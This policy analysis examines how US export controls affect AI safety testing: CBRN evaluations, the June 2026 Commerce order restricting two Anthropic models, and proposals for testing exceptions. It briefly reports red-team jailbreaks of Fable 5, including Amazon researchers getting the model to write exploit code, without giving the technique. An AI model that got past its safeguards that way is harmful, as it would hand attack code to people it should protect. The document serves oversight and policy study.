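Omissions are less misleading when the developer explains them. Li and colleagues disclosed that WMDP leaves out additional information about how someone might release a potential pandemic pathogen, because they did not want to spread that information. In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model based on GPT-5.5, OpenAI explained that it left out evaluation results for abilities outside biology because they were comparable to GPT-5.5's. Readers can check that explanation against the earlier results. Without an explanation,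 they can't tell whether the developer skipped the topic, tested it privately or considered it irrelevant.

### Applying safeguards without proof of danger

A developer that cannot test a topic fully can assume that the model has the dangerous capability and apply safeguards. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

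OpenAI sets the High threshold at a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but chose to be cautious. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review.

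OpenAI said it took this approach because the evidence was uncertain, but the same approach could help a developer that is waiting for export licenses. The developer could protect the public without first proving that the model was dangerous, so an incomplete test would do less damage. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends this kind of precaution as a model for other developers.

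Red-teamers still have to check that safeguards adopted as a precaution work, and any answers they get from the model may be export-controlled. OpenAI itself tested ChatGPT agent's biological knowledge and let the UK AI Security Institute attack its safeguards.

Assuming that a model has reached one threshold also does not show whether it has reached the next. OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical, and the company used evaluations to conclude that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met the High threshold in biology and chemistry but not the Critical one. A developer that had only assumed High capability would not know how close its model was to needing stronger protection.

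Outsiders may also be unable to confirm that safeguards are in place. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, argues that a claim to have implemented OpenAI's High security controls would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". This criticism applies mainly to internal security, such as protection against model theft, because users can at least test refusals by trying to get past them.

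The wording of a system card does not always show whether a developer found a capability in testing or assumed it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was "treating" updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. "Treating" could reflect test results, precaution or both.

### A checklist for reading a system card

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It may not explain why a test has gaps, but a reader can look for them with these questions:

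1. Which topics did the developer test? Check chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks separately, because a section titled "CBRN" may contain results only for biology. If the card does not mention a topic, treat the risk as unknown.

2. Who did the testing? Find out who wrote the questions, who read the dangerous answers and who graded them. If a government agency tested part of the model, check whether the card gives its findings or only mentions that it took part.

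3. What stood in for the real task? Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, and work with harmless organisms measures general laboratory skill. Neither shows that someone could complete an attack. For a trial with people, check how many took part and how experienced they were.

4. What did the developer withhold? It can protect dangerous details and still publish the number of questions, the number of attempts and the scores. It should also describe the kind of material it removed and give the reason.

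5. Does the conclusion claim more than the test could show? A low score on public questions does not prove that a model is safe, and a small trial that finds no significant difference does not prove that the model gives no help. If the developer "treated" a model as dangerous, look for test results before concluding that it is.

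## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

Under the deemed export rule, a developer can keep foreign specialists on a test as long as it withholds controlled passages from them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models themselves, so withholding passages was no longer enough. For 18 days Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person could use its new public model, Claude Fable 5, even for a harmless test.

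### From the first letter to the reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that imposes a license requirement on one company for named items. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, quotes his demand for an "individually-validated license" before any export of either model, including a deemed export. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government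 directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The British government asked the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

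Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The decision let Anthropic release the model to more than 100 U.S. institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place.

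On June 30, Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models in another letter, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick explained that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests, according to Fortune (2026).

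The table shows how long the license requirement lasted for different testers.

| Foreign persons | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own employees | 18 days | 14 days |
| Employees of listed organizations | 18 days | 14 days |
| Everyone else, including foreign government testers | 18 days | 18 days |

For the last four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a license but not Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Commerce has not explained why.

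### How the order differed from the deemed export rule

The British tester in Palo Alto can normally use an AI model without a license, provided it doesn't give him controlled technology. The June order controlled use of the model itself, so he would have needed a license even to ask Fable 5 to correct the spelling in a letter. Classifying the model's answers or limiting the test to questions from published papers would not have removed that requirement.

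The order also did not distinguish between allied countries and others. It would have barred the Canadian and the Briton in the six-person team from Fable 5, just as it would have barred the Chinese national. The green-card holder could presumably have kept access, since the EAR do not treat him as a foreign person. But Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", and a cautious company might have excluded him until Commerce clarified the point.

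Developers can usually read export rules before they hire people or plan a test. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, contrasts this with the June order, which came with little notice. Applying for a license would not have helped much, because at BIS's 2025 average processing time of 62 days, an application filed on June 12 would have received an answer around August 13, six weeks after the restrictions ended.

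A foreign specialist could also have used a restricted model without logging in to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns on Mondaq that companies may have to block access through internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that routes prompts to the model. Test software often routes prompts this way, so a Canadian engineer who started a batch of test questions in a program that called Fable 5 would probably have counted as using the model.

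The developer might still have been able to have a U.S. person run the questions and show the Canadian any answers that contained no controlled technology, because reading a saved answer is different from using the model. Passing her follow-up questions to the model would have been riskier, since she would in effect have been using it through a colleague. The public accounts of the letters do not make clear whether either arrangement was allowed.

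### The legal grounds

In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

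The main objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never receives the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website.

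Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS lacks the authority now. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes propose a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already claims.

The remote-access objection may not apply to every employee. An engineer who works directly with a model's weights or source code receives much more than a customer does, so Commerce would have a better argument for requiring a license. A red-teamer who only types prompts is in nearly the same position as a customer.

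It is also unclear what kind of item Commerce thought it was controlling. Information counts as technology under the EAR only in relation to some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one. A January 2025 rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration has declined to enforce, covered model weights but not models as such. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the government's approach treats access to an AI capability like sharing controlled technical knowledge. He considers it debatable whether current law supports this.

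The order's worldwide scope is hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person. The government could answer that an intelligence service can get access through a company in a friendly country. According to Semafor, U.S. officials worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry is a good reason to check Anthropic's partners, but it does little to justify barring a Canadian who works in the company's San Francisco office.

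Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a June 18 letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for emerging technologies. They also requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision and asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They wanted answers by June 26, but Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

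### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a U.S. company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It had been using Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". The company asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. It argues that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

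That is probably Legion's best argument. The act exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court, so a claim that the order was merely unreasonable would face a serious obstacle.

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the court could dismiss the case as moot, with no live dispute left to decide. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue a similar order again, since Lutnick reserved the right in his June 26 letter to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change". There appears to be no reported ruling as of mid-October 2026, and it is unclear whether the case is still open. The order's legality is therefore unsettled, and a developer that received a similar letter would have to comply or risk penalties while it challenged the restrictions.

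### What happened to the testers

Any foreign red-teamers at Anthropic lost the right to use Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days, unless the company obtained licenses for them, and there is no public sign that it did. The timing was bad because Anthropic spent those weeks building a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests to Fable 5. Anthropic has not said how many of its red-teamers are foreign persons or whether their absence slowed the work. The company finished the classifier within 18 days, so any delay was short.

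A minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that the UK AI Security Institute had access to both models before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to The Stack, the head of the institute's red team, Xander Davies, wrote on X on June 9 that he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 "within a few hours of access". Davies claimed substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak, though not a complete one.

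Three days later, the order's terms covered the institute's British staff. License Exception GOV, which can authorize transfers to allied governments, probably would not have helped, because Lutnick had demanded an individually validated license. The June 26 exemption probably did not help either, because Semafor describes the approved organizations as American.

The institute therefore probably lost access on June 12, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed this. The institute was testing Mythos 5 by July 25–28, so any gap lasted no more than about six weeks. Access to Mythos 5 abroad did not automatically return when the restrictions ended. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend the model to more of its domestic and international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks,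 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. There is no public evidence that the June order caused that wait.

No developer or institute has identified an evaluation that the order delayed or cancelled. This may be partly luck, because the order came three days after the models' release, when the main pre-release tests were over. Anthropic says its own teams, the U.S. government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. An order two weeks earlier would have interrupted that work.

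There is more evidence of harm to people who use AI models to test other software. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the ban hampered efforts to find and fix software flaws. But they described a general effect, and The Next Web's account gives no examples of flaws that went unfixed.

### The Amazon finding

The order came after researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the concern to senior officials.

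Anthropic considers the finding minor. It says eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. This matters because restricting one model does little good if an attacker can use another. But Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product, and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account.

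Anthropic then trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company concedes that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. It reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

The episode could discourage testing, though this is an inference. A developer that invites outsiders to attack its model now has reason to fear that even a modest finding will reach the government and lead to the model's removal from the market. It might respond by choosing fewer outside testers or requiring stricter confidentiality agreements. Researchers could also become more reluctant, since Amazon's report contributed to an order that interrupted its own sales of Fable 5, and a foreign researcher who reported a similar flaw might lose access to the model she was studying.

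The administration's account suggests a different incentive. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns. Lawfare takes a similar view and adds that, according to one official, the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. If the administration is right, the order penalized a poor response to a finding, and developers should conclude that they need to investigate reports quickly, which would encourage disclosure. Developers can't be sure which conclusion to draw, because the June 12 letter did not explain what Anthropic should have done.

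There is no public evidence so far that anyone withheld a finding or cut back outside testing because of the order. Anthropic instead opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant ones. These steps don't rule out less visible effects elsewhere.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Commerce has not committed to using the scale, but if the government adopted one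 like it, developers could better predict which findings would lead to restrictions and would have less reason to avoid looking for minor jailbreaks.

### Sorting people by nationality

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in a single evening. It could not rely on customers' locations, because the order covered foreign nationals in the United States but not Americans abroad. A business account can also serve thousands of people whose nationalities Anthropic has never had a reason to ask about.

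An evaluation team is much easier to sort. A developer with a technology control plan already lists its testers' export status and can revoke foreign persons' access to a model in minutes. The list should also include automated programs and the people who control them. The developer should decide in advance which U.S. persons would take over if half the team lost access during a test.

### Approving organizations along with their foreign staff

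Under the June 26 letter, Commerce approved organizations instead of individual users, and an approved organization's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without separate licenses. The passage Axios quotes excludes no nationality. As worded, it would let a Chinese citizen employed by an approved U.S. company use the model, but not a British citizen at an unapproved hospital in London.

This helped mixed teams because a listed organization could assign whoever was best qualified without waiting for a license for each person. It also suggests that Commerce was willing to rely on an employer's safeguards, even for a model it had considered too dangerous for any foreign person two weeks earlier. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. But he did not publish a standard for other organizations to meet, and he kept the right to change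 the list "at any time".

The exemption would have left gaps for many capability evaluations. It covered employees, but developers often rely on outside specialists, and the quoted wording doesn't mention contractors. A foreign virologist who advised a listed company for two weeks might still have needed a license. The exemption also applied only to the model, not to its output. If Mythos 5 had given a Canadian employee a controlled method for making ricin, the ordinary deemed export rule would still have required a license.

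### Informal limits on foreign testers since June

The administration has since relied on requests to developers. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until U.S. authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A U.S. official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

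Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

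These requests were narrower than the June order because they did not stop developers' own foreign employees from working on a test. But they kept out an experienced team before release, when its findings would be most useful. They also left outsiders with less to challenge, because a developer that agrees to a request does so voluntarily, while an export order can be contested in court, as Legion did.

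The White House reversed its position on British testing in October, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On October 12, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). As of mid-October, no second order like the one to Anthropic appears to be public, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a general rule on foreign access to AI models. A developer planning a test with foreign staff therefore has no published standard for judging whether its next model might prompt a similar order.

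## Rule changes proposed for safety testing

OpenAI asked for clearer rules on October 27, 2025, more than seven months before the June order. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking it to direct BIS and DDTC either to issue general authorizations for exports and deemed exports related to safety work in CBRN "and other sensitive domains" or to confirm that companies don't need authorization. Companies could then test with "vetted personnel" without waiting for individual licenses.

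### OpenAI's request for a general authorization

A general authorization would change more for a test team than any other proposal. Lehane did not suggest limiting it by country, so all four foreign members of the six-person team could read the virus, ricin and modified-agent passages as soon as they passed vetting. The developer would not have to predict what the model might produce, because the authorization would cover a type of work instead of a list of documents.

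Confirming that no authorization is needed would achieve less than changing the rules. The EAR plainly require a license to release a confidential method for making ricin to a Canadian, and BIS can't remove that requirement through interpretation. It would have to amend the regulations or create an exception. Confirmation would be more useful where the text is unclear, as with the ban on supporting weapons work.

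DDTC has used general authorizations before. In 2022 it began a trial of two open general licenses, which let approved users in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom transfer some unclassified military items among themselves without requesting permission each time. The trial covered transfers between foreign recipients, so it is only a limited precedent for a license covering a U.S. company's own staff.

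Critics could reasonably object to the word "vetted" because Lehane did not say who would vet testers or what would disqualify them. A developer under pressure to release a model might therefore approve its own testers. In the same letter, he asked for legal immunity for companies that test whether models produce child sexual abuse material, and he proposed that such testing require strict containment and protocols cleared by the Justice Department or a similarly reputable body. He proposed no such safeguards for CBRN work. OpenAI could reply that the request takes up only a few lines of a letter mostly about energy and industry, and that the agencies would write the conditions.

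The evidence for the request is also thin. Lehane gave no figures for delayed or canceled tests, and OpenAI would benefit commercially from releasing models sooner. The request may still be justified, but the agencies would need more evidence to judge how much relief to give.

### Written guidance and fixed response times

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting with guidance. They want BIS and DDTC to explain which licenses, including existing multiyear ones, suit AI evaluations, and to set response times for applications. They also want BIS to confirm that genuine evaluations don't need a license under the ban on supporting weapons work.

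That last confirmation would help everyone on the team, including the U.S. citizen, since the ban applies to her too. It would also add little security risk, because BIS could limit it to genuine testing and keep the controls on sharing information.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company can already ask the agency for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a license or is likely to get one, but the opinion does not oblige the agency to issue the license later. Published guidance would spare each developer from asking separately and would help small evaluation firms that can't afford much legal advice.

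Asking BIS for clarity is risky because it might adopt a stricter reading than companies now use. If it decided, for example, that a model's compilation of public facts is controlled technology, a developer that had been sharing such compilations would have to stop. But civil liability is strict, so the developer already bears the risk that BIS will take this view after the fact. It would do better to learn BIS's view before a test than during an investigation.

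Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how short the response times should be, which matters a great deal in a three-week test. If both agencies took ten days to answer, a South African specialist whose employer applied on the first day could read the controlled material for only the last 11 days. If the model produced something outside her license on day 8, she couldn't read it until day 18, with three days left. With a five-day limit, she could read it by day 13, with eight days left.

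BIS could not meet a ten-day deadline on its own, because other agencies have 30 days to make their recommendations. Those agencies would have to agree to answer sooner or leave these cases to BIS. A fixed deadline could also encourage officials to refuse difficult applications or send them back. Approving each organization's security plan in advance would reduce this risk, since officials would need to check only the new specialist or topic.

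### A narrow exception and the people it would leave out

Bloomfield and colleagues also propose an EAR license exception and a parallel ITAR exemption. Approved organizations could use them to share evaluation material with foreign specialists without getting a license each time. The conditions might include a list of low-risk countries, biosecurity rules for the organization, personnel screening, records kept for government review, and periodic audits.

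The exception's value depends largely on which countries it covers. Bloomfield and colleagues don't name any, but the Australia Group's members are an obvious choice. An exception limited to their nationals would add little except ricin and saxitoxin, because they can already receive most pathogen technology without a license under the EAR. It also would not help the South African or the Chinese national.

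BIS could instead admit everyone except nationals of countries that raise particular concerns about chemical and biological weapons. It already keeps a list of these countries, which includes China but not South Africa. The table compares the two limits for the four foreign specialists, assuming that the ITAR exemption uses the same countries as the EAR exception and that everyone passes screening.

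| Specialist | Cannot read without approval today | Still cannot read if only Australia Group nationals qualify | Still cannot read if only countries of concern are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | Ricin, modified agent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Briton | Ricin, modified agent | Nothing | Nothing |
| South African | All three passages | All three passages | Nothing |
| Chinese national | All three passages | All three passages | All three passages |

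A limit to Australia Group countries would remove four of the ten current barriers, while excluding only countries of concern would remove seven. The ITAR exemption would account for two of the four barriers removed under the first limit and three of the seven under the second. If BIS acted but DDTC did not, the Canadian and the Briton still could not read the modified-agent passage.

The ITAR exemption would also need a rule for people who have changed citizenship. Without one, a Canadian virologist born in China could fail a country test that a Canadian-born colleague would pass, and be excluded even if she poses no greater risk. DDTC could count only current citizenship and screen for continuing ties to other countries.

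Another option is to base an exception on the employer, as BIS did in its January 2025 rule on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the controls did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in a group of favored countries. A testing exception written this way could cover a South African or a Chinese national on a developer's permanent staff, but it would not cover visiting academics or short-term consultants. BIS never enforced the rule, so it is unknown how well the provision would have worked.

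The other conditions could also exclude people. A university laboratory might be unwilling to seek approval, accept audits and keep restricted transcripts for one professor's two weeks of work. An evaluation firm with five employees might find the cost too high. BIS could let the developer hold the approval and take responsibility for outside specialists who work on its systems, so the laboratory and the small firm would not need their own approval.

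Security officials might worry more about abuse of a testing exception than about the exclusion of foreign testers. Someone could call weapons research an evaluation and use the exception to collect production methods. Screening and audits would make this harder, but an audit might find a leak only after the information had spread. The records would also be sensitive because they would hold the most dangerous answers from many tests in one place.

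A sensible exception would therefore restrict the material as well as the people. BIS could let a foreign specialist read transcripts on the developer's own system without copying them, and exclude the few answers that would help an attacker most. Her review would still have a gap, but a much smaller one than today's. Lehane's letter recommends periodic review and expiry dates for future AI regulations. BIS could apply both to the exception by ending it after two years unless the audits showed that it was working.

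### The Wassenaar controls on hacking tools

The closest precedent for rewriting export rules to protect testers is in cybersecurity. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinates controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 its members agreed to new controls related to "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to extract data or change how a program runs. They wanted to keep companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments.

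The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers also need that technology. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher may write code that exploits it and then explain the code to the company that can fix the flaw. If the company's engineer is a foreign person, that conversation could be an export.

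BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. The proposal would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that could exploit undisclosed flaws. BIS received more than 260 comments. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, and argued that a global company should be able to share information covered by the controls with its engineers wherever they work. BIS never put the proposal into effect.

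HP's withdrawal from a hacking contest in 2015 gave critics a concrete example. The company's Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for newly discovered flaws and reports them to manufacturers, had planned to run Mobile Pwn2Own at a Tokyo conference that November. HP pulled out in September, citing the difficulty of getting import and export licenses in real time in Wassenaar countries. The conference organizer, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent more than $1 million on legal research before withdrawing.

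HP's immediate reason for withdrawing from the contest was that Japan had already adopted the Wassenaar controls. BIS's proposal was not in effect. The Zero Day Initiative, by then owned by Trend Micro, brought the contest back to Tokyo in 2016, before the Wassenaar members had agreed on their main changes. Export rules can stop a legitimate test, although in this case another company found a way to hold it.

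The United States renegotiated with the other members, with the security researcher Katie Moussouris on its delegation. In December 2017, the members excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure includes finding a flaw and analyzing it with the people responsible for fixing it, while incident response covers sharing the information needed to deal with an attack.

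BIS adopted the revised controls and License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) in October 2021. Both took effect in March 2022. ACE allows companies to send the controlled items to most countries without a license, but not to embargoed destinations. It restricts exports to government users in many countries, and companies can't use it if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without the owner's permission. ACE is narrower for private recipients in countries such as China, but still covers vulnerability disclosure, incident response and deemed exports.

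A developer can already use ACE for the cyber part of a capability evaluation. If a model produces a controlled hacking tool, the developer can usually show the tool to a foreign colleague in its U.S. office without a license, unless the colleague is working for a restricted government. The biological part has no equivalent exception.

### What the precedent means for CBRN tests

The most useful part of the precedent is its definition of legitimate work. Under the 2017 amendments, a researcher's explanation of a flaw qualifies because of its purpose and recipient, however dangerous the flaw is. BIS could similarly define a CBRN evaluation as testing whether a model gives controlled information and analyzing the result with the people responsible for grading the test or building the safeguards. This definition would cover a foreign grader or a foreign safety engineer, but not a colleague in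 sales.

The security researchers also had better evidence. They could point to a canceled contest and an estimate of how many licenses a company would need, while AI developers have published no similar example or estimate for CBRN tests. If developers want an exception, they could confidentially tell the agencies how many specialists they excluded, how long they waited and which parts of the test they changed, without revealing what the model produced.

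The delay of more than eight years between the first Wassenaar agreement and ACE affected researchers less than a similar delay would affect CBRN testers. For most of that time, BIS had not adopted the new intrusion-software controls, so U.S. companies didn't need an exception from them. The controls on biological technology already apply, so developers have to obtain licenses or exclude people from tests for as long as negotiations last.

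The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could act faster this time. A national license exception would not require agreement among Wassenaar's members, and the Australia Group leaves individual licensing decisions to its members. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim rule on chips, took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. BIS could introduce a testing exception the same way. But ACE is an exception only to the EAR, so DDTC could not use it as a model for the ITAR half of the problem.

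The comparison with software security is weaker because a company can fix a software flaw, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen protocol that has spread. The reasons for involving foreigners also differ. A researcher has to tell a foreign software company about a flaw in its product because only that company can repair it. In a CBRN test, the developer that fixes the model is usually American, and the foreign specialist provides expertise that a U.S. specialist with the same knowledge could provide instead.

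These differences justify stricter conditions than those in ACE, including screening, audits and limits on copying. An exception is still warranted, because a developer can't improve its safeguards if nobody on the team can tell which of the model's answers are correct.

### Testing by cleared Americans

The opposite approach is to give the dangerous parts of the test to cleared government staff, who could compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of real weapons programs. But the team would be smaller than under a U.S.-persons rule. Full security clearances normally go only to citizens, which would exclude the green-card holder as well as the four foreign persons, so only one member of the six-person team could qualify.

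Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and a voluntary review process (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

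President Trump did not mention CBRN tests in the order, so a biological evaluation still needs the same licenses. The Commerce Department, which includes both BIS and CAISI, only consults on the design of the process, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The order expressly does not require licensing or preclearance for new models. HSF Kramer questions how free developers are to refuse the government access, because Commerce restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the order even though the company had given the government a preview. A developer might therefore hand over its model to avoid similar restrictions.

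Secrecy makes the government's work hard to check. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government released 132 pages of records after Protect Democracy requested them and sued, but that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's dual role of setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. The paper recommends independent checks by federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security center, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. These checks could catch mistakes in the benchmark, but they would take extra time, and assessors who worked with the classified material would still need clearances.

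CAISI would be the natural place for biological testing inside the government, but it has weakened since Lehane asked the White House to strengthen it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. As of November 8, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

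Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article from June 2026, argues that private auditors licensed by the government would do safety testing better than federal agencies, because they could pay technical experts more, buy computing power faster, and might be trusted more by foreign governments. The author had worked in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, a company the auditors would inspect. He accepts that national security agencies should test models in areas where the government has most of the relevant knowledge, such as nuclear weapons.

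Like accredited evaluators, licensed auditors would still need export authorization for their foreign staff. Congress or the agencies could solve this by making the auditors eligible for the testing exception. The government would then approve a small number of organizations and inspect them regularly, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

### What had changed by December 2026

As of December 1, 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published guidance, a license exception or an exemption for AI safety testing. Both agencies had changed or proposed to change other export rules that autumn, so they had not stopped rulemaking altogether.

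BIS's November 19 rule mainly restricts foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips, and the agency's summary lists no exception for safety tests. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its separate control on model weights. A foreign evaluator who handles a model's weights therefore no longer has to consider that control, but the licensing rules for the model's answers are unchanged.

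The repeal had been on BIS's regulatory agenda. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes a plan to complete it, along with the export measures in the administration's AI Action Plan, by September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year. Those measures concern enforcement, chips and the promotion of U.S. technology abroad. BIS would probably have to divide its attention between them and a testing exception.

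An exception for biological information might also need support from outside BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's unusual announcement that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. If BIS doesn't fully control its own chip rules, persuading its officials may not be enough.

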